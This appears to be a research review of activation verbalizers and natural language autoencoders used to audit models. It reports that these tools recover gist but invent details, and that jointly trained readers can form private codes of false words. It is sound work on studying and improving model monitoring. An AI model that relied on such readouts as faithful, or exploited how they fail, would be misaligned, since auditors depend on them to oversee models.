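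### A test on which details score higher than gist

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared several decoders on 1,560 texts of at most 64 tokens. The texts came from six sources: Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, emotional writing such as tweets and film reviews, users' requests to chatbots, and instructions telling a model how to behave. Each decoder received only the activation of the last token. One language model wrote a gist question and a detail question for each text, and another graded the decoders' answers against the text from 0 to 4. The researchers rescaled these grades to run from 0 to 1.

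Three of the decoders learned to answer questions directly from an activation. Two were an activation oracle and a LatentQA decoder, which the researchers retrained on their own data. The third, the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV), uses a small adapter network to translate activations into a form the decoder can read.

The researchers' own method, AVPO, separates reading the activation from answering the question. A model called the inverter first tries to write out the source text from the activation, without seeing any question. Another model then answers the question from this reconstruction alone. The inverter starts with ordinary training on source texts. The researchers then have it produce eight reconstructions of each activation, score them, and train it to prefer the best to the worst. They can repeat this preference training for several rounds. The score is:

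R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G and D are the grades on the gist and detail questions. A is the anchor score, which measures how well the proper nouns and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", only "Alice" matches. The source has three items and the reconstruction has two, so the anchor score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.4.

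These are the results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, with each decoder built from the same model and reading from its best layer:

| Decoder | Gist questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| UAV | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.59 | 0.62 |

All five did better on the detail questions, and the trained decoders showed the same pattern on a larger model from Mistral. But the two kinds of question differ in how easy they are to guess, so their scores cannot be compared directly, and the higher detail scores do not disprove the idea that decoders recover the gist and lose the detail.

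One test text asks for a diagnostic quiz of Likert-scale questions about students' social media use. The gist question, "What is the text mainly focused on?", contains no hint of the answer. The detail question, "What type of questions should the quiz include?", reveals that the text is about a quiz. Since only a few types of quiz question are common, a decoder could score points on the detail question without recovering anything from the activation.

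The grading also makes the gist questions harder than they sound. A vague answer gets zero, and so does one with the right category but the wrong specifics. For a Wikipedia text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, the researchers treat "An award ceremony was held" as too generic, although it is correct as a coarse gist. Some of the detail questions ask about theme, tone or intent, and nobody separately checked that the two questions for each text were distinct.

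In a further experiment, Qwen3-4B decoded its own activations, and the results suggest that the detail questions partly measure gist. When the researchers rewarded the inverter only for its gist answers, its detail score rose from 0.34 to 0.42, slightly more than when they rewarded it only for its detail answers (0.41). But the gist reward also lowered the anchor score from 0.23 to 0.20, so the inverter answered more detail questions correctly while matching fewer names and numbers. The anchor score is strict because it requires exact matches, but it comes closest of the three scores to measuring verbatim detail. It stayed below 0.25 under every reward the researchers compared.

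### Harmful requests and patients' notes

Two smaller tests by the same researchers allow a fairer comparison. They used 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of notes about fictional patients, both unlike the texts the decoders had trained on. Every request came with the same questions, as did every patient summary. The researchers also measured how well a model did with no context at all, and how well it did with the original text:

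| Information requested | No context | Three question-trained decoders | AVPO before / after preference training | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the harmful request | 0.07 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Category of harm | 0.26 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Patient's sex | 0.70 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96 / 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Main complaint | 0.11 | 0.46–0.52 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.99 |
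| Age, to within two years | 0.20 | 0.32–0.39 | 0.49 / 0.27 | 1.00 |
| One other clinical finding | 0.00 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Patient's name | 0.00 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 1.00 |

The outer columns make it possible to allow for guessing, by calculating how far a decoder moves from the score with no context towards the score with the original text:

share recovered = (score − no-context score) / (original-text score − no-context score)

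LatentQA scored 0.57 on intent, so its share is (0.57 − 0.07) / (0.99 − 0.07), or 54 per cent. Its share is 44 per cent for the main complaint, 24 per cent for age and 9 per cent for the name. The expected pattern returns on this measure, with the share falling as the question moves from theme to detail.

The exception is the patient's sex, which all three question-trained decoders recovered almost perfectly. It has only two likely values, and other parts of a note, such as a complaint about irregular periods, can reveal it. Decoders may recover a detail that fits closely with the theme even when they miss an arbitrary one, such as a surname. After preference training, AVPO did no better at identifying the patient's sex than a model with no context.

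The intent scores are averages of graded answers, and an answer with the right general topic but the wrong goal earns half marks. The oracle's score of 0.54 therefore does not mean that it correctly identified the intent of 54 per cent of the requests. One request asked for a podcast script on why women are inferior to men. LatentQA's answer, "points on why women are better than men", scored zero. It recovered a comparison between the sexes but reversed the claim.

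When asked for a patient's name, the question-trained decoders nearly always gave a false one. UAV did so 87 per cent of the time, LatentQA 90 per cent and the activation oracle 99 per cent, counting initials and placeholders. In two of the three clinical examples that Zhao and colleagues print, the oracle answered "NAME_1", which looks like a label from an anonymised chat log and would probably not fool an auditor. Other false details were more convincing. One summary described a 67-year-old woman who had slept badly since her son's death three weeks earlier. It mentioned no medication, but UAV reported sertraline and the oracle reported citalopram, both antidepressants. LatentQA reported warfarin, a blood thinner, which does not fit the theme.

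AVPO invented a name in only 6 per cent of cases before preference training and 10 per cent afterwards. It seldom recovered the right name either, so it usually gave no name. An auditor would generally prefer a missing name to a false one. AVPO may invent fewer names than the other decoders partly because its inverter writes the reconstruction before anyone asks for a name, while the others have to answer a question that presupposes one. Four rounds of preference training also raised the share of reconstructions with heavy repetition on the main test from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent.

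### Vague answers and how to reduce them

A decoder can avoid false details by being vague. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested an oracle on activations from Qwen3-32B as it worked through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information, whether it was uncertain, and whether it was considering alternatives. Claude Opus, as judge, classed 49.4 per cent of the answers from 77 probes as vague or generic. The sample size gives a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of so many problems that an auditor learns almost nothing from it.

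More specific answers were often wrong. In one problem, the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle when some of them were identical. The oracle's answer was that the model was considering "the different arrangements of the letters in the word 'BANANA'". Arranging the letters of BANANA is a standard textbook example of counting arrangements with repeated items, so the answer had the right kind of mathematics but the wrong objects.

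Sometimes the gist was wrong too. When the model was working out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, the oracle described it as missing the number of fish caught on the first day and considering how many eggs two hens had laid. The oracle got little right except that this was a word problem about quantities. Jakkli and colleagues regard vagueness as the bigger problem, but the combination of vagueness and error makes it hard to get anything useful out of an answer.

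Bauer and colleagues designed their improved oracles partly in response, and their benchmark, AObench, measures both problems. One of its eleven tests checks whether the oracle gets the subject completely wrong, as it did with the ice cubes. Another gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts to see whether its answers change as they should.

The benchmark's hallucination score, where higher is better, rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. It combines four of the tests: avoiding obvious errors, identifying the problem's subject, spotting missing information and predicting numbers. Specificity rose from 0.08 to 0.21, where zero is chance level, so the answers became more concrete but many were still vague. Hallucinations became more common when the researchers first introduced their new training questions. They attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims,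 which a judge can more easily identify as false.

Bazzani and Mossing found the same trade-off with NLAs. Adding a reward for true claims in only the last 50 training steps made the readouts more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. A decoder's accuracy is hard to interpret without a measure of specificity, because a decoder that output only "this is a text about history" might never be wrong about a history passage.

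### Which decoders, layers and texts show the pattern

"Right gist, wrong detail" best describes NLAs and question-trained decoders that read a middle or late layer, when the detail is a name, quotation or other item that is hard to guess from the theme. It fits AVPO less well because AVPO more often leaves names out. It also fits the original oracles poorly on reasoning problems, where even the gist may be vague or wrong. Exact numbers from a model's own calculations are even harder to recover.

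Activations retain some detail. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that lets an ordinary language model reconstruct a 16-token Wikipedia passage from the activation of the passage's last token. Across four target models, the reconstructions scored between 0.46 and 0.64 for word overlap, so the method recovered roughly half the words. A judge model gave them 0.64 to 0.75 for preserving the key entities and 0.86 to 0.92 for staying on topic. The three scales differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. As the passages got longer, the method recovered a smaller share of the words but preserved the meaning relatively well. This matters for audits, where transcripts often run to thousands of tokens.

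NLA readouts also contain some detail beyond the topic, as Lek and colleagues showed using 658 pairs of similar texts. Each pair came with a question that the two texts answer differently. In their example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic and the same words but give different answers to who lent the book. A judge model chose between the two answers using only a readout, so a readout that mentioned the loan but not the lender would not help it.

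In NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the judge did better than chance when given the right readout, and the benefit grew during training. Late in training, the readout raised the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the target model. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability of the correct answer to about 68 to 82 per cent. The source text did not support most of these NLAs' assertions, so a readout can contain information about who did what even when most of its individual claims are unreliable.

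The best layer to read depends on the decoder and the kind of information being recovered. In the AVPO comparison, every decoder did badly on early layers. The activation oracle did best at layer 27 of Llama's 32 and got worse at the last layer, while LatentQA and UAV held steady or kept improving. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracle for Qwen3-8B did best at layer 22 of 36, and better still when it read five neighbouring layers together. In Rep2Text, grammatical structure was clearest in early to middle layers and meaning in middle to late ones.

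Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in step as they supplied more token positions. When they asked the original oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone and 2.10 with the last 50. Many of the low scores for detail come from tests that supply a single activation, so those scores may understate what an oracle could recover from a longer stretch of text.

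Emotional writing was the easiest kind of text to decode in the AVPO comparison. Decoders recovered it well even from fairly early layers and gained little from later ones. News and scientific writing gained the most from later layers. Wikipedia text was among the hardest at every layer, with low scores for both gist and detail. The gist of an encyclopedia entry often consists of details. For example, a summary of the entry on the 54th Directors Guild Awards that didn't name the awards would omit most of what the entry was about.

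## Why the theme survives and details are lost or invented

A decoder may get a detail wrong because the activation doesn't contain it, or because the activation contains it but the decoder fails to state it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls the first a storage gap and the second a readout gap. In either case, decoders often write something false rather than something vague, largely because their training does little to discourage false statements.

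When a readout omits or invents a name, the auditor needs to know whether the activation lacks the name or the decoder failed to extract it. A better decoder can help only if the name is in the activation. Otherwise, the auditor has to read a different token or layer.

### What a single activation holds

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require every activation to hold everything the model has read. The theme of a passage helps predict almost every later word, but a surname helps only when it is about to come up again, and attention can then retrieve it from the earlier token. An activation from the middle of a passage should therefore hold the theme more reliably than the names.

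Dingeto's measurements on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B fit this expectation. The NLA reads layer 20, and Dingeto trained linear probes on the same activations, scoring them so that 0 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. The probes scored about 18 per cent on gist and about 6 per cent on specific facts when they read one position at a time. When Dingeto averaged the activations over many positions, the gist score rose to about 50 per cent, but the score for specific facts stayed near 6 per cent at every layer from 16 to 27. A linear probe can miss information that a more complex decoder would find, but the NLA's own reconstructor did no better than the probes on these facts.

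Some of the missing details appear in later layers. Dingeto took 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token, applied the model's final output step to the activation at several layers, and checked whether the true value was among the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The true value ranked that high in 0.6 per cent of cases at the layer the NLA reads and in 10.1 per cent at layer 27, perhaps because attention fetches some details only when the model is about to use them. Even so, reading a later layer would recover only a small share of these details.

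It is hard to know exactly what an activation from real text could contain, so Dingeto also trained small models on stories made from a template with five blanks: a person's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a fixed sentence in the middle, after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The name comes up again later in the story, so the model has to carry it forward. It doesn't need the place or the object again, and these fade from the activation.

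### Details that the decoder leaves out

In a second set of synthetic texts, about customers in a marketplace, probes could read some details from the activation 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the NLA stated the same details correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. Even when a detail was fully readable, the NLAs stated it correctly 44 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the training run.

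Dingeto found a similar shortfall in Pythia-160M, a small language model that had been further trained to keep certain words readable in its activations. When a probe recovered as many of these words as the NLA did, about 80 per cent of the words it reported were right, compared with between 44 and 63 per cent for the NLA. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements eliminated the difference.

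The warm start, which trains the verbalizer on model-written summaries, probably accounts for part of the readout gap and for many of the invented details. The model that wrote the summaries could see the whole passage, so a summary may quote a surname that the activation doesn't contain. The verbalizer can't learn to read that surname from the activation, but it can reduce its training error by learning which kinds of surname go with which themes. Over many thousands of examples, it learns to write detailed summaries whether or not the activation contains the details.

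Zhang and Turner's initialisation study supports this explanation. They called an NLA's claim plausible if it was true of the source text. After a normal warm start, before any reconstruction training, a judge model rated only 21 per cent of the claims plausible. Reconstruction training reduced the figure to 7.6 per cent.

### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction training need not correct these habits, because the reconstructor needs text that identifies an activation, and text can do that without describing it correctly. In ordinary speech, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest even if his glass contains water. The warm start and the penalty that keeps readouts readable don't help, since neither checks whether a claim is true.

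Dingeto devised a way to measure how much the reconstruction depends on a single claim. The first step is to score the reconstruction by its direction:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from unrelated texts, so r is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. The next step is to change one claim c in the readout to a false alternative, leave everything else alone, and score the reconstruction again:

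Δr(c) = r(original readout) − r(readout with c changed)

A claim is grounded if changing it lowers the readout's score by more than a chosen threshold. This drop is Δr. Suppose a readout scores 0.84, and changing "Paris" to "Madrid" lowers the score to 0.83. Then Δr is 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.05 the claim about Paris is not grounded. The term "grounded" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the reconstructor relies on the claim, which can still be false.

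The readouts of the released Qwen NLA had an average score of 0.84. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from them, which a language model had picked out as important. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1 per cent of the claims were grounded. The figure was 4.2 per cent at a looser threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at a stricter one of 0.10. Changing nearly any one of these claims would have left the reconstruction almost as good.

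Dingeto treats the 2 per cent figure as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control with topics known to be present in the activation, a test based on the same score recovered the topic only 28 per cent of the time. The test can also miss a detail that a readout conveys in several places, because changing one claim leaves the others intact.

The result also depends on careful editing. One model Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote text around the target claim, and these extra changes inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3 per cent of the time.

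Dingeto also altered whole readouts to find out what the reconstructor was using:

| Change to the readout | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The score therefore depends much more on meaning than on exact wording. Dingeto concludes that gist accounts for the score. The table alone doesn't establish this, because masking content words, which include names, removes specifics along with the theme. The claim-by-claim test supports the conclusion more strongly.

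Dingeto tried two methods of training the verbalizer to make more grounded claims. Both raised the score used in training, mainly by merging and repackaging sentences, but the readouts did not improve on the claim-by-claim test. When a judge with access to the truth chose the best of five readouts, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent. Accurate readouts were too rare among the candidates for selection to help much.

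### Private codes

The claim-by-claim test also exposed false claims that the reconstructor relies on. In one of the synthetic stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's output was a story about Mia at the market with a mirror, who goes on to paint and finds a shell. This readout had a score of 0.94, although only the name was right:

| Claim | True value | Drop in score when Dingeto changed the claim |
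|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false claims and hardly used the true one. The oddest of the three is "paint". The activation comes from a point in the story before the activity is mentioned, so the word couldn't be based on the activity. The reconstructor had instead learned to associate the word with some other property of the activation.

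Dingeto calls this a private code, without implying intent. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so if the verbalizer tends to write "market" for a certain kind of activation, the reconstructor learns to turn "market" back into that kind of activation. Codes developed in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto scored the same readouts with a separate reconstructor never trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims remained grounded. If the separate reconstructor were simply worse, the true claims should have lost their grounding too.

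It is less clear whether the NLAs that auditors use contain private codes. Scores for the released Qwen NLA survive paraphrasing, which counts against a code made of exact wording. That result doesn't rule out a code in which one place or name regularly stands for another, because a paraphrase would usually keep the substitution. In ordinary Pythia-160M, without the extra training, 48 per cent of the words an NLA stated were grounded but only 6 per cent were true, which looks much like a code. Pythia-160M is very small by current standards, and Dingeto didn't test any frontier models.

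### True information that earns no reward

Reconstruction training can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues prove this for an ideal reconstructor, so the problem would remain even with unlimited training.

Their proof assumes that the activation H and the reconstruction u both have length 1, as in the released NLAs. The squared distance between them is then:

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2(H · u) = 2 − 2(H · u)

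The reconstructor has only the readout z to work from, and many different activations could lead to the same readout. Let μ be the average of all these activations. The expected error is then 2 − 2(μ · u). The reconstructor minimises it by choosing the u that points in the same direction as μ, which gives:

smallest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Only the average of these activations matters here. A statement that narrows the possibilities without changing that average can't reduce the expected error, so it can't raise the verbalizer's average reward.

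Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations in two dimensions, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, and the smallest expected error is 2. Suppose the readout correctly identifies the activation as horizontal. That eliminates half the possibilities, but the remaining two, right and left, also average to zero, so the smallest expected error is still 2.

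How often this happens with real readouts is an open question. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a true detail will usually move the average at least slightly, so including it will improve the reconstruction somewhat. The proof also shows only that a true statement may go unrewarded, whereas Dingeto's claim-by-claim test found a different problem, that replacing a claim with a false one usually makes the reconstruction almost no worse.

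### What Flow-NLA changes

In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, the reconstructor receives the readout and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and it has to remove the noise. A statement in the readout can then earn credit for ruling out possibilities that the noisy copy leaves open.

Suppose the true activation in the four-direction example points right, at (1, 0), and noise moves it to (0.55, 0.5). At the noise level in the illustration, the probability of "right" given only the noisy copy is 51 per cent and that of "up" is 44 per cent, so the best guess is a compromise between the two. A readout of "horizontal" rules out "up" and raises the probability of "right" above 95 per cent. Across all the noise levels used in training, this readout improves the reward by about one bit, the information gained by answering a yes-or-no question with even odds.

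To compare the two methods, Lek and colleagues had a judge model divide each readout into assertions and check them against the source text. Their measure, assertion risk, is the percentage that the text contradicts or doesn't support:

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard training, rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |
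| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |

Flow-NLA readouts had the lowest assertion risk on all three models where they were tested. They were about as useful as standard readouts for identifying properties of the source text, but less useful for predicting whether Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, scoring 69.6 compared with 73.6 for standard readouts.

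Most assertions in Flow-NLA readouts are still unsupported. Under standard training, assertion risk and the share of text taken up by unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points after the warm start. With Flow-NLA, both stayed near or below their starting level, so it mostly keeps the problem from getting worse, and much of the problem is already present after the warm start. Its reward doesn't check whether a claim is true either, and the proof doesn't explain why false claims should become less common. The researchers acknowledge that differences in how they ran the two methods limit what can be attributed to the new reward.

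These percentages exclude predictions about later text and statements about the model's hidden computation, which may be the claims an auditor cares about most. The judge skipped them because they can't be checked against the source text.

### False names that help the reconstruction

An independent researcher's experiment seems to contradict Dingeto's figure of 2 per cent. The researcher trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B until it reached an FVE of 0.41, then rewrote 400 of its readouts in two ways. One version replaced all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind. The other kept the original names, numbers and quotations but changed the topics and styles.

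Replacing the specifics lowered FVE by an average of 0.22, while changing the abstract content lowered it by only 0.07. For Anthropic's released NLA, the drops were 0.39 and 0.10. Yet about 90 per cent of the specific claims in the researcher's readouts had no support in the source text, so the reconstructor was getting much of its information from names that were mostly false.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they look. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, and the independent researcher changed all the specifics together. Suppose a readout contains 15 specifics, and changing any one of them lowers the score by 0.015. None would count as grounded at a threshold of 0.05, but changing all 15 could lower the score by more than 0.2. (The experiments used different scores, so this shows only how both results could be true.)

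Specific names also convey the theme. In one readout, the researcher changed "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment", and FVE fell by 0.89. The swap changed the topic from mapping to finance, while the rest of the readout still described mapping software. It therefore tests the loss of a topic as much as the loss of a name, and perhaps also the effect of a contradictory description. Replacing Bing Maps with another mapping service would be a fairer test of detail.

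Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed in another way that coordinated changes matter. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the NLA's readout suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced every "rabbit" in the readout with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed activations from the old and new readouts and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house". The edits clearly affected the reconstruction, but the experiment doesn't show how much each word contributed.

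Zhang and Turner's study suggests how readouts full of false claims can work. After a warm start on false summaries, their NLA had an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary NLA. Reconstruction training raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.70, even though nearly all of the first NLA's claims remained implausible.

They offer two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly, and an NLA they trained on only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. This may also help explain the result of the swap experiment, which replaced quotations along with names. The second is that the false claims vary systematically with the text, so a reconstructor can learn what each one indicates.

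Reconstruction training removes some kinds of content. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, the sentence vanished from the readouts within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false name that varies with the theme can survive because it gives the reconstructor useful information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also cites the study as evidence that reconstruction doesn't select against false claims, while noting that it didn't check the accuracy of the judge model that rated them.

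This is consistent with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deletion compares a claim with no claim. A true claim is usually the most informative, but a false claim on the right theme still helps reconstruction more than no claim. The claim-by-claim test compares one specific claim with another, and the difference in reconstruction is usually tiny. Training therefore rewards the verbalizer much more for including a name than for choosing the right one.

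The independent researcher's next experiment supports this. It added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. During 800 further training steps, the share of the NLA's names and numbers that appeared in the source rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while reconstruction stayed about equally good, with FVE moving from 0.413 to 0.419. The NLA may not have recovered more details, since it could also have raised the share by naming fewer things or choosing safer ones.

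### How far the comparison with human memory holds

The inventions are much like those in human memory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, someone who remembers only "farm animal" may report a cow that was never on the list. Likewise, a verbalizer with little more than "Korean dynasty" to work from may name a historical record that the passage never mentions. A listener could still infer from the cow that the list contained farm animals, and the reconstructor can infer the theme from a false name in the same way.

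The comparison with human memory breaks down because people who lose a verbatim trace usually have no other record to consult. A language model can use attention to retrieve the exact words from earlier tokens, as long as those tokens stay in its context. An activation may therefore lack a name that the model can still use.

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models for false memory. They gave each model 12 DRM-style word lists, in which the words relate to a theme word that is left out, and then asked whether individual words had appeared. The three larger models correctly rejected the missing theme words between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the time, whereas people given the same lists wrongly accept about 70 per cent of them. Gemma2-9B was the only model with a sizeable effect, rejecting every unrelated new word but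 just 79.8 per cent of the theme words.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a small effect in GPT-4.1, which wrongly accepted 11.4 per cent of the theme words and 5.3 per cent of other new words. They describe this as consistent with the human illusion, though it is far weaker. Two smaller open models in the study rejected every theme word.

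In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can reject a lure whose internal representation looks just like that of a studied word. They represent each word as a vector and suppose that a memory system accepts any word whose score, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes a threshold. If the vector for "sleep" is an average of the vectors for "bed", "rest" and the other words on the list, its score is the same average of their scores, so any threshold low enough to accept all the listed words also accepts "sleep".

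In their experiments, a search system that compared vectors in this way wrongly accepted 58 per cent of the missing theme words, or lures. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the list in its context, accepted none. Barman and colleagues say that the lures are also indistinguishable from studied words in the language model's hidden states, but their measurements for individual lures come from two text-embedding models. They declare a financial interest in a company, Dynamis Labs.

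A decoder that receives one activation is limited in much the same way as the search system, because it can't go back to the list. The proof covers only simple scores of this kind, and a decoder may find distinctions that those scores miss. But it can't check a detail that its activation lacks, even when the target model could check it easily.

The target model can also fail to look up details correctly. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 made-up pairs of objects and locations to study, then tested it on both the real pairs and new combinations of the same parts. The model wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of the new combinations when each object and location appeared in only one pair, and 52.5 per cent when each appeared in 20, although it still recognised almost all the real pairs. False acceptances also increased as the test went on and the context grew. In Barman and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B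 retrieved facts almost perfectly with fewer than 100 similar facts in its context, but failed almost completely with more than 200. Current models are much stronger, so these exact limits probably don't apply to them, but a long transcript full of similar files, users and tool calls could still cause the same kind of confusion.

The other important difference is that in human recall the same person stores the event and reports it, while in an audit one model processes the text and a second, the decoder, writes the readout. The readout therefore also reflects the decoder's own tendencies. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs read the same target model, but one produced about ten times as many plausible claims because of the summaries used in its warm start. A false detail in a readout is therefore poor evidence that the target model represents it as true.

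In the login example, if a readout from the middle of the edit gives the wrong username, the model may still have the right one in its context and be about to write it into the code. An activation from the token where the username appears would be a better source, and the edited file would be better still.

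## Whether a readout reports the activation or the decoder's own knowledge

A correct detail in a readout can also come from the decoder rather than the target model. In the login example, "security concern" is accurate, but the decoder could have produced it in three ways. The activation may represent a concern about security, which the decoder puts into words. The decoder may instead recover the name of a nearby password function (text inversion) and infer the concern from it. Or the decoder may not use the activation at all, since it is itself a language model and "security concern" is a good guess if the auditor's question mentions a login system.

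A decoder's answer can combine information from the activation with the decoder's own knowledge. Suppose the target processes a sentence about the United States, and an auditor asks the decoder for the country's currency. The target may already have retrieved "dollar", in which case the activation contains it. But the decoder could also recover "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" itself. The answer would be the same either way, because most decoders start as copies of the target and have nearly all of its knowledge.

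It matters whether a readout reports the activation or the decoder's own knowledge, because the auditor can already read the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether decoders provide anything more. It defines privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. A readout without privileged information might still save an auditor some reading, but it isn't independent evidence about the model.

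### Four controls

Researchers have several ways to find out where a decoder's answer came from:

| Control | Procedure | Result that counts against the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Give an ordinary language model the transcript and the same question | It does as well as the decoder |
| No activation | Ask the decoder the question without supplying an activation | It still gives the right answer |
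| Swapped activation | Supply an activation from a different text or model | The answer stays the same |
| Identical tokens, different history | Read the same words after different earlier text | The answer stays the same, or repeats the earlier text |

A decoder that answers correctly without an activation may still use one when it is available, so it is useful to compare the decoder's scores with and without the activation. Swapping in a different activation tests more directly whether the decoder uses it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to a related method that ranks candidate concepts. It keeps the candidates fixed, swaps the activation and checks whether the ranking changes.

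The control with identical tokens is harder to interpret than it looks, because an activation also carries traces of earlier text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues took cases where an oracle had correctly identified why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. They edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason, but left the tokens they read unchanged. In 8 of 15 cases the oracle's answer changed correctly, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. For example, when the model had checked only the units digit of 17 × 23, the oracle described it as uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". (In a separate test, on missing information, the oracle's answers hardly changed at all.)

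A stricter version keeps the whole text the same and changes the model that processes it. Any difference between the readouts must then come from the models' weights.

Text inversion is a concern for NLAs too. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the input word for word would satisfy the reconstruction objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but a readout of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer contexts in the training data.

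### Li and colleagues' tests

Li and colleagues began with six kinds of factual question from earlier decoder evaluations, such as which sport an athlete plays or which company makes a product. A LatentQA decoder reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64 per cent, as did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text but no activations.

The researchers then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, and gave the ordinary copy only the rebuilt text. The copy again averaged 64 per cent. A high score on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the input, but not that the decoder reads the target model's knowledge about that input.

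To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of facts about fictional people, including their country of origin, favourite food and favourite sport. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews containing these facts, and used a decoder that had never seen them. The decoder then had to answer questions about a person from the target's activations. There were three versions of the data, and these are the average scores across six attributes:

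| Facts the target learned | Text only | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 15% | 33% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 1% | 4% |
| Invented people with invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did reasonably well only when it could guess the answer from the name. With activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones.

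In a further test, Li and colleagues taught the decoder a larger set of invented facts. Its accuracy averaged 24 per cent when the target had also learned them, and 27 per cent when the researchers replaced the target with a model that had not. Guessing would score at least 10 per cent, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the answers in the second case can't have come from the target, which had never learned the facts.

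### Censored topics

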